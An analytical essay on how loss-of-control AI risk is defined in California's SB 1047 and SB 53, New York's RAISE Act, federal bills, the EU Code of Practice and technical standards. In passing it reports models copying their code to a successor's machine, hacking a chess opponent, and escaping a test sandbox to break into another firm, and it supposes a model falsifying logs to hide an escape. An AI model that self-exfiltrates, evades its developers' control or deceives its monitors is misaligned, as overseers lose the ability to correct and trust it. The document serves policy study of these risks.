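When the bill reached the state Assembly in June 2024, the privacy committee's staff openly argued for it on the basis of long-range risks. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) began with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of "loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". It repeated that phrase when it called the bill a strong framework for oversight. It also reprinted the extinction statement and much of the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and described the bill's subject as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".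 It quoted a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, which argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms.

Wiener's own statement in the same document was milder. He wrote about benefits for medicine and climate science and about the lessons of letting new technology grow unchecked, but didn't mention extinction.

The bill's wording was closer to his statement than to the staff's. An April version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, listed "hazardous capabilities". By June the drafters had turned these into a list of "critical harms":

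- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, causing mass casualties
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage
- a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it, with the same level of harm
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

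Extinction therefore appeared in the argument for the bill but not in its definition of harm. Even before the veto, the drafters described the danger in terms of weapons, crimes and sums of money, though they set no number for "mass casualties". The last item in the definition left the list open, so a regulator could have included a kind of disaster that nobody had foreseen.

One dispute over the list shows how hard it was to define what AI adds to a danger. Earlier drafts counted a harm only if it would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. Committee staff pointed out that the law might not cover a robot on a stabbing spree, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. They replaced the condition with a narrower exemption for information that a model provides but people can find elsewhere, and a version of that exemption is now law.

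The bill would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely and to have a written protocol giving "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have banned the release of any model that posed such a risk. From 2028, an accredited outside auditor would have had to certify each developer's compliance. These rules applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times as much computing as any model then in existence. The staff thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could cause a critical harm.

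Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the escape of its weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds), and a critical failure of the controls on it. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt.

Opponents objected mostly to cost, feasibility and liability. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. It also found a flaw in an early version, which exempted developers who could show that a model lacked hazardous capabilities but required them to show this before training, when there was no model to test. The committee removed the exemption, but it was still difficult to give assurance about untrained models.

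### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he contrasted it with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". He wanted regulation to depend on a system's actual risks rather than its cost and computing power, since smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also rejected any solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

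Much of this is the language of the present-hazard framing. But Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He was asking for evidence to support a forecast of the technology's trajectory, which is a lower standard than proof that it had already done harm. Wiener answered in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis.

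Newsom's objection to size mattered little in the end. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after his veto, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It also reserves its heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, which makes size more important than before. The smaller and more specialized models that Newsom had worried about remain outside it. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill mainly in requiring far less of developers, and it had the support of a report that Newsom had commissioned.

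### The 2025 expert report

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report at length in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its July analysis of the new bill. Wiener said there that the report emphasized "growing evidence" for the risk of severe harm from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some of the evidence came from the companies. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with major cyberattacks, and that a version in the next few months might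 reach the critical level. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

This was close to the trajectory analysis Newsom had asked for. It used measurements of current models to support a claim about models months away. The working group also advised lawmakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

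The report also considered harms that had not yet happened. It cited the energy industry, whose internal documents had described speculative but possibly irreversible consequences and included simulations of future harm. The group argued that outside scrutiny of that work could have led to better decisions. It also warned that sufficiently capable AI systems might learn to deceive people and evade oversight. The long-range concern remained, now supported by test results and comparisons with other industries.

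The committee's own argument changed in the same direction. Its staff had opened with the risk of extinction in 2024, but in July 2025 they opened with the evidence dilemma, quoting Bengio's international report. They mentioned the extinction statement only at the end of a passage on loss of control, after describing several experiments. In one, a model due for replacement copied its code to the computer meant for its successor. In another, models that were losing at chess tried to hack their opponent. The staff classed loss of control as a malfunction, alongside bias and false output, and called it one of the "less-established" risks.

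Different analysts wrote the 2024 and 2025 documents, so personal style may explain part of the difference. But largely the same people were behind both bills. Wiener wrote both, and two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This fairly strongly suggests that advocates restated a long-range concern in terms of current, measurable evidence, at least when arguing for SB 53.

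### What changed between July and September 2025

The table compares the July draft of SB 53 with the enacted law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Part of the bill | July draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
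| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Evading control | Included | Included |
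| Report if someone gets at the model's weights | Always | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Report a loss of control | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Report a model that deceives its developer | Always, unless a test was designed to elicit this | Only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July draft defined "dangerous capability" in a separate list, which the September amendments reworded and merged into the definition of catastrophic risk. The July draft would have covered a criminal who used a model to help with a devastating cyberattack. The enacted law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a hacker who directs the model closely. This change made the law weaker on misuse, a risk that the present-hazard framing usually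 stresses.

The change to "a single incident" makes the definition less likely to cover slower dangers. Under the July wording, thousands of small thefts by a model could have been counted together as one scheme and reached $1 billion. The enacted wording makes that much harder to argue. It also largely excludes scenarios in which people lose control gradually, without a single disaster.

Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 made the law broader, but the other changes in the table mostly narrowed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. They exempted lawful activity of the federal government, information that people can get from other sources, and harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not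 materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as damage to property, so a market crash would not qualify on those losses alone.

The same amendments removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Instead, they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The enacted law also omits two requirements that Wiener had agreed to in July, which would have made companies disclose whether they could shut a model down and report when a model first crossed certain danger thresholds.

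Anthropic supported SB 53, telling the committee that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and would formalize what Anthropic and other leading companies already did. That is a reason to expect wide compliance, but it also suggests that the law would change those companies' behavior only modestly. Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still wanted amendments. They argued, as Newsom had in 2024, that lawmakers should consider a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They could now quote the governor's own expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds for developers.

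The mixed group of supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction, as well as Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which work on the control and alignment of advanced AI. The list doesn't include their reasons, but their support looks like the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas recommended, in which people back a measure without settling on a shared reason.

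### The test in SB 53

Under AGORA's copy of SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to meet three conditions. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's work on a frontier model must threaten to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. And the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

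- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53's line about evading control goes further than SB 1047, whose list of critical harms had no such entry. SB 1047's provision on crimes committed by an unsupervised model might have covered many of the same events, but a model could evade its developer and cause a disaster without doing anything recognizable as a felony. SB 53 also names loss of control in its findings, the opening passage where the legislature gives its reasons.

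However, a model that evades its developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk in law only if someone can connect it to dozens of casualties or a billion-dollar loss. An escape that does little damage may still frighten a researcher, because it suggests what a more capable model could do.

Human extinction and a chemical plant explosion that killed 51 people would both exceed the threshold. The law has no separate category for harm that people could not recover from, so a developer can satisfy the definition while concentrating on smaller, better-understood disasters.

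Large developers have to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. But the Assembly committee noted that the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so each developer chooses its own thresholds.

### What New York and Illinois copied

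New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled the wording of its own law. The bill as passed used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at no fewer than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

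The sponsor still gave long-range reasons. New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* cited expert warnings about hacking, biological attacks and "society losing control over general-purpose AI". But the operative wording came from California's SB 53. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amendments, has the same casualty figure of more than 50 and the same last item in its list of three behaviors, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the clause in the same form.

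A few words can decide whether a company has to report an incident, and summaries of the statutes do not always match the text. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists a loss of control that causes "loss of property" among the incidents reportable in California, but the enacted law requires a loss of control to cause death or bodily injury. Booth's account of the July 2026 break-in simplifies in the other direction, giving the 50-casualty threshold as the condition for disclosing any incident. California requires companies to report a loss of control that injures even one person, and some cases of deception that injure nobody.

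New York did make some changes of its own. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the two laws:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
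| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's legislature originally set penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The amendments also postponed the law's start to January 2027, but they made the law stricter on one point. As Gluck notes, the legislature's version counted harm only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's activities and the developer's actions were a substantial factor in it. The amended law uses California's broader test of material contribution.

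New York's new office can write rules and add reporting requirements, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature update certain definitions. If the incident rules turn out to miss important warnings, New York could probably respond faster.

Illinois restored one of the provisions California had removed. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028.

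### Two federal proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on the day Newsom signed SB 53, relies on testing rather than the disclosure used by the states. It would bar developers from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation program. One aim of the program would be to assess the likelihood of a loss of control. The bill defines loss of control by the system's behavior, such as subverting oversight or pursuing goals its operators did not intend, without requiring a minimum number of casualties.

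That definition is closer to what alignment researchers worry about, but it is harder to apply. Ordinary software often behaves in ways its designers didn't intend, so an official would need to distinguish dangerous departures from trivial ones. A casualty threshold avoids that judgment, but it excludes dangerous behavior that happens to do little harm.

California had narrowed which losses of control count as incidents, but the definition in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, includes those in which nobody is injured.

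### A model escapes and nobody is hurt

Suppose a company tests a frontier model's hacking skills in a sandbox. The model finds a software flaw, reaches the internet and copies files from another firm's servers. Engineers stop it a day later. Nobody is hurt, but the other firm spends $2 million on repairs. This example resembles the July 2026 break-in but leaves out details that could complicate the legal analysis.

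AGORA's text of SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, so the company's lawyers would check each:

1. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The model evaded its developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, so its behavior is on the list. But $2 million is far below $1 billion and there are no casualties. On the natural reading, this does not apply.
2. A loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Control was lost, but nobody was injured.
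3. Unauthorized access to the model's weights, or their removal or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury. Even if the model had copied its own weights to an outside server, the missing injury would rule this out.
4. Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. This is the only possibility left. Exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception. If the model had falsified its activity logs to hide the escape, it probably would be.

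Deception alone would still not be enough. The law excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion probably wouldn't cover deception during a test of hacking skill, though a company could argue that it does. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and engineers might disagree about whether falsified logs show that or just a badly designed test. The company makes the first judgment, and it has a reason to blame the test.

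SB 53 would therefore not require an incident report for an escape that involved no deception. The company might mention the escape in its next confidential summary of internal risks, which it normally sends every three months. If its published framework promised to report such events, failing to do so could lead to a penalty. Neither ensures that the state would learn of an escape in time to respond.

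The result is probably the same in New York. Gluck describes the two laws' incident definitions as identical, and the 72-hour deadline affects only how quickly a company must report a qualifying incident. But Gluck also attributes to New York a standard of "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, which could cover an escape without confirmed harm. Still, Alex Bores complained about the weakened act after the July break-in, which suggests that he did not expect the amended version to require disclosure.

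Under the FRONTIER Act's definition the escape would count as an incident, since a loss of control does not need a victim.

The earlier California drafts would have treated the same event differently:

| Text | Would the escape be reportable? |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Probably, within 72 hours, if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Probably, within 15 days, because the loss of control cost another firm money |
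| SB 53, enacted | Not unless the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably the same as SB 53, with a 72-hour deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a loss of control without injury |

Incidents in which an AI system escapes control without injuring anyone are among the best early evidence about loss of control. In July 2025, the Assembly committee quoted the expert report's observation that governments in other fields collect and learn from near misses as well as accidents. The September amendments removed much of the duty to report near misses involving AI.

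### What became law and what did not

The states adopted the parts of the concern about loss of control that they could tie to measurable harm. In California, loss of control reached the third step of uptake. The law names it, defines it in terms of a model evading control, and gives developers duties concerning it. But apart from a narrow provision on deception, developers must report loss of control only when it causes injury, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets a threshold for casualties or monetary damage.

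SB 53 left out several provisions of SB 1047 that did not depend on harm having occurred, including the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and the open-ended category for unforeseen disasters. The ban came closest to a rule about alignment, because a developer that could not give reasonable assurance about a powerful model's behavior would have had to hold it back, whatever the reason for the uncertainty. Neither bill required anyone to work on long-horizon alignment.

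The present-hazard framing only partly explains this narrowing. Newsom's demand for evidence shaped the second bill, and the final wording is consistent with a preference for measurable harm. But the September amendments responded to industry objections, and they cut back the treatment of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which are a present hazard. The definition also left out deepfakes, biased decisions and lost jobs, which the committee's staff had described at length. The narrowing reduced developers' duties on both long-range and present risks, which doesn't fit well with the idea that one displaced the other.

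## Standards bodies and the EU Code of Practice

American lawmakers kept loss of control in their frontier AI laws by tying it to thresholds for casualties and property damage. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets no such thresholds. It requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks, including loss of control, and its drafters removed discrimination from that list. The Code therefore contradicts the idea that policy always favors present harms, though technical standards fit that idea much better.

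### How the Code came about

The Code is a voluntary guide to the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signing it gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the Act, though signing alone does not prove compliance. The safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups wrote that they assumed the systemic-risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

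The Commission's AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Nearly 1,000 participants took part in the process, according to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief from the think tank European Policy Centre. They could comment on each draft, and sent 354 responses to the first, but the chairs decided what to change. A few specialists could therefore keep a risk on the list even when many participants objected.

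### Four drafts

The table follows six risks through the drafts. "Listed" means that companies had to treat the risk as systemic.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
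| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed | Optional | An example to consider |

The first draft of the Code had one line on loss of control, about the inability to control powerful autonomous models. It also invited companies to look for risks beyond its list, such as major accidents or mass surveillance.

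The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) sorted risks into two formal tiers. Companies would have to treat five risks as systemic and to consider "additional risks", including invasions of privacy and child sexual abuse images. The chairs said they had chosen the five by looking for harm that would be fast, hard to reverse or likely to set off other harms. They also wanted risks that major international frameworks already recognized and that a model's developer could assess with methods that existed or could "reasonably" be developed.

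The chairs judged that loss of control met these practical criteria, even though the criteria resemble the present-hazard framing. The phrase about methods that somebody could develop probably helped, because it meant a risk could be listed before a finished test existed.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination to the second tier of risks, which became a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration". The list also included privacy, sexual abuse images, the environment and democratic processes. The chairs restored the name "loss of control" because participants had found it clearer. They also expanded its description to cover alignment with human intent or values, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

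### Objections to the first list

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organization, objected to the list from the start. In its comments on the first draft, CDT Europe accepted that the Code should weigh both the likelihood and the severity of a risk, but thought the drafters had let severity dominate. It saw little evidence that current or imminent models added much to the danger of cyberattacks or weapons beyond what existing technology allowed, and it called loss of control "quite fuzzily conceptualised". Bias, which researchers had documented in existing models, came last on the list.

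CDT Europe also argued that companies would give priority to the risks named in the Code, so money spent on speculative dangers would be unavailable for established ones, especially at small companies and open-source projects. It wanted the drafters to add privacy and sexual abuse images to the list, broaden the entry on discrimination, and order the risks from least to most speculative.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) made a similar case for the smaller developers who use its platform. It described loss of control as "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". It argued that the main source of large-scale harm was careless commercial use of immature systems, which the list left out. One example was faulty AI-written code causing a global outage like the one that followed a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike.

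Hugging Face suspected that the list followed the safety frameworks of a few large developers because the drafters needed measures those developers would accept. It argued that this put smaller companies at a disadvantage, since they depended on shared research, which was scarce for the more remote dangers, while large companies could build elaborate scenarios and run their own tests.

Some of these criticisms had an effect. Hugging Face had pointed out that automated AI research is not itself a harm, and the second draft no longer listed it as a separate risk. The draft also defined loss of control much more specifically. But the complaint about missing evidence has not held up well. Nineteen months after Hugging Face called loss of control speculative, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could fairly answer that a weak sandbox is the kind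 of careless engineering it had warned about.

### Protests against the third draft

The optional tier caused a much wider protest. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's own definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. CDT also joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's charity 5Rights and others in signing *Civil society’s urgent warning*, a letter to the responsible EU commissioner. The signatories expected several practical consequences:

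- Companies would choose which risks to examine, where earlier drafts had asked them to investigate and find out.
- Outside assessors would look only at the risks a company had chosen.
- Businesses that build products on a model would get less information about the other risks.
- Responsibility would move to those businesses, although the model's developer often knows more about its flaws.

Negotiators of the AI Act, including the European Parliament's lead negotiators and a representative of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states, sent their own letter in late March 2025. According to the civil-society letter, they argued that developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must also assess those models' effects on fundamental rights, without first asking whether the effects are severe enough.

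*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) uses the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as an example. The model's reported training computation was below the Act's threshold, but the AI Office could designate it as a systemic-risk model because it had many users. Testers had found harmful bias in it, and data protection authorities had opened investigations. If its developer signed the Code as drafted in March, the company would have to assess the model for loss of control but could leave out discrimination. Two of the three writers belonged to the Code's working groups, and Laura Caroli had helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser.

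### The chairs' reasons

In the notes to the third draft, the chairs gave two main reasons for narrowing the list of risks. The AI Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most advanced capabilities. The chairs also considered some of the removed risks serious but "better addressed" elsewhere, in the Act's rules for particular uses of AI, in data protection law and in the EU's laws on digital services and markets.

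The chairs gave a third reason in an explainer, which the civil-society letter quotes. They wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on a safety framework that many companies already used. The letter's signatories replied that all but one of those companies' frameworks did not meaningfully address human rights or child abuse images, and that Google's and Meta's omitted bias.

The legal argument has support on both sides. A weak model can discriminate just as a strong one can, so discrimination is hard to describe as specific to the frontier. But Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cite research suggesting that advanced models discriminate in less obvious ways, which would make part of the problem specific to them. Both sides could also cite the Act's recital on systemic risk, a passage that explains the law's purpose. It mentions harmful bias and discrimination as well as "unintended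 issues of control", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration.

The argument about other laws is reasonable for discrimination in hiring, where the AI Act puts duties on whoever supplies the hiring system. It is weaker for sexual abuse images, because often only the developer can inspect the training data and remove such images before a model learns from them.

### What the final text requires

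The final text was a partial retreat. Torchio and Goodger welcomed it because, in their view, it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, but this is only partly right. An appendix names five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and companies must draw on a list of examples when they look for systemic risks. The examples include discrimination, privacy, mental health, the environment and concentration of power. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies go through this process before each major decision, such as releasing a model.

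But the same appendix also lists four "specified" risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Unlike loss of control, discrimination is a risk that a company must consider but can then judge not to be systemic for a given model, perhaps because older models have the same flaw.

The Code defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It names possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-improvement and power-seeking. The Code has no threshold like the one in California's SB 53, so a company must examine how people might lose control even if nobody can yet estimate the number of victims.

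The Code also requires companies to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have reached. In the recitals, signatories accept that they should extrapolate from current trends where scientific data are incomplete. This partly addresses the evidence dilemma, since a company can't wait for proof of harm before it considers a risk.

The Code also treats some of the concern about distant risks as ordinary computer security. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces a passage on insider threats, which include dishonest employees and models that try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work. The passage prescribes sandboxes and isolated code execution to prevent self-copying. An inspector can check that a sandbox exists, but a sandbox can fail, as it did when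 OpenAI's models escaped from one in July 2026.

Torchio and Goodger found that companies have to send the AI Office their full report on a model only when they release it. This gap matters especially for loss of control, because a model that escapes during internal testing could do its damage before the regulator has read anything about it. The third draft did require companies to report within five days if a model copied its own weights out of secure storage, whether or not anybody was hurt, but that report would come after the weights had left. Torchio and Goodger also regretted that the final text dropped protections for whistleblowers.

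The Code treats misalignment as a source of risk that a company must look for and keep at a level it can justify as acceptable. This does not require anyone to solve long-horizon alignment. How well companies can test for misalignment is a separate question.

### Why loss of control stayed on the list

One explanation is the scope of the safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models and only risks specific to them. This scope favors including loss of control and tends to exclude bias. The federal documents that Hung and colleagues counted had no such restriction, and most never mention misaligned goals.

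It also helped that several leading developers had already published frameworks on weapons, hacking and dangerous autonomy, so the list asked them for work they had partly begun. Most large Western developers signed the Code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that xAI found the list of risks easier to accept than the rules on copyright and transparency. Industry acceptance therefore helped the Code cover a long-range risk, whereas industry objections in California narrowed the coverage of one.

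The choice of drafters probably mattered too, since Bengio and several other chairs had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years. It is hard to say how much, because the same experts also put discrimination on the first two lists.

The chairs removed discrimination from the list because of their reading of the Act and their view of other laws. They could have kept it without dropping anything, since nothing limited the list to four entries. The outcome resembles what proponents of the distraction argument would expect, because a present harm was removed while a more speculative one stayed. CDT Europe's argument about limited staff and money inside companies could still prove right, but checking it would require figures on how signatories divide their safety budgets, before and after signing.

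A politician can be concerned about both kinds of risk. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, signed the protest in defense of fundamental rights. Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026) reports that, at a session on the Code during the 2026 summit in India, he called for work on safety and deployment to proceed together, with particular attention to military AI and loss of control.

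### How technical standards are made

The AI Act is a product safety law that depends heavily on harmonized standards, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. European standards bodies write these technical rules at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The bodies responsible for AI are CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are national standards bodies.

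ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, jointly publish international AI standards. Their committees aim for consensus, which the two bodies define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from any important group on a substantial issue. The process often takes about three years.

Consensus makes it easy to leave out a disputed hazard. Suppose most members of a committee want a chapter on loss of control, but a large national delegation considers the idea science fiction. The others can argue for another year or publish the standard now without that chapter. Data quality and record keeping are easier to agree on because nobody doubts that they matter.

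Standards writers also need clauses that an inspector can check. ISO and the IEC define a requirement as a statement with "objectively verifiable criteria". *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows what this takes for one known hazard, the leaking of personal data, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put email addresses into the model's input and counted how often it revealed them. It never did so without an example of another leak to copy, but it did so 51 percent of the time after one example and 84 percent after three, and an auditor can turn rates like these into a grade.

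It is much less clear what an auditor would count to grade loss of control. Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for an auditing company and have an interest in showing that audits are difficult and valuable, but their general point is convincing. Nearly all existing lists of AI risks only name the risks.

The format of a standard also matters. A management-system standard tells an organization how to do things like assign responsibility, assess risks, keep records and correct mistakes, but lets it decide which risks are relevant. An auditor would check that the risk assessment took place, so a frontier developer that included loss of control could pass, and so could a company that had never thought about it. The format doesn't guarantee good treatment of known hazards either. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that existing rules assume there are measurable versions of "fairness" and "accuracy"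 without explaining how to produce them.

### Misuse and loss of control in the main documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes voluntary guidance after public comment. Its *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024 lists twelve risks, including easier access to weapons information, cyberattacks, bias, privacy and environmental harm, but not loss of control. The profile covers risks for which there was already empirical evidence and excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" systems. A recital in the EU Code, written a year later, instead supports extrapolating from trends to identify risks.

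An earlier draft of the profile, from April 2024, mentioned misaligned goals and deceptive behavior by AI in its entry on how people and AI systems interact. The final definition mentions neither and deals instead with people who trust a system too much, avoid it without good reason or become emotionally attached to it.

In January 2025, NIST's AI safety institute issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The guidance focuses on deliberate misuse by people and covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons in detail. It takes the term "dual-use foundation model" from the 2023 executive order, whose definition also covered models that might evade human control through deception.

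ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, covers "establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving" a system for managing AI within an organization. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. It requires companies to assess the consequences of a system's "intended use and foreseeable misuse" for individuals and societies. It does not name loss of control as a risk. The nearest entry is "level of automation", in an annex of possible risk sources.

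A less prominent ISO/IEC document, the 2024 technical specification TS 8200, does cover the controllability of automated AI systems. It describes how a person can observe a system's state, take over from it and hand control back. A technical specification has less standing than a full international standard, and committees often use one when a subject is still developing.

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The standards concern high-risk AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants or operates safety equipment. The Act requires suppliers of these systems to deal with the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", including those from foreseeable misuse. A human overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button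 or a similar procedure".

| Document | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Covers weapons information and cyberattacks | Leaves out speculative risks from future systems |
| NIST's misuse guidance | Its whole subject | Outside its main scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requires companies to assess foreseeable misuse | Doesn't name it; lists level of automation |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Not its subject | Treats it as controllability |
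| European standards for high-risk systems | Cover foreseeable misuse | Treat it as human oversight and robustness |
| EU Code of Practice | Lists weapons, cyber offence and manipulation | Lists and defines it |

Standards bodies have thus excluded loss of control from some documents and covered part of it under narrower terms in others. A stop button is useful when a system goes wrong but doesn't resist being stopped, and an operator can take over from a machine whose state is visible. The long-range concern is about a system that hides what it is doing or works around its supervisors, and the Code includes both in its definition of loss of control. Someone could comply fully with a rule on human oversight and still have no protection against either.

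### Delays, agents and committee members

The European standards are more than a year late. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedures to finish the main ones by the last quarter of 2026. The following month, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028, largely because companies had no standards to follow. Since experts need this long to agree on risk management for hiring software, they seem unlikely to agree soon on how to control superhuman systems.

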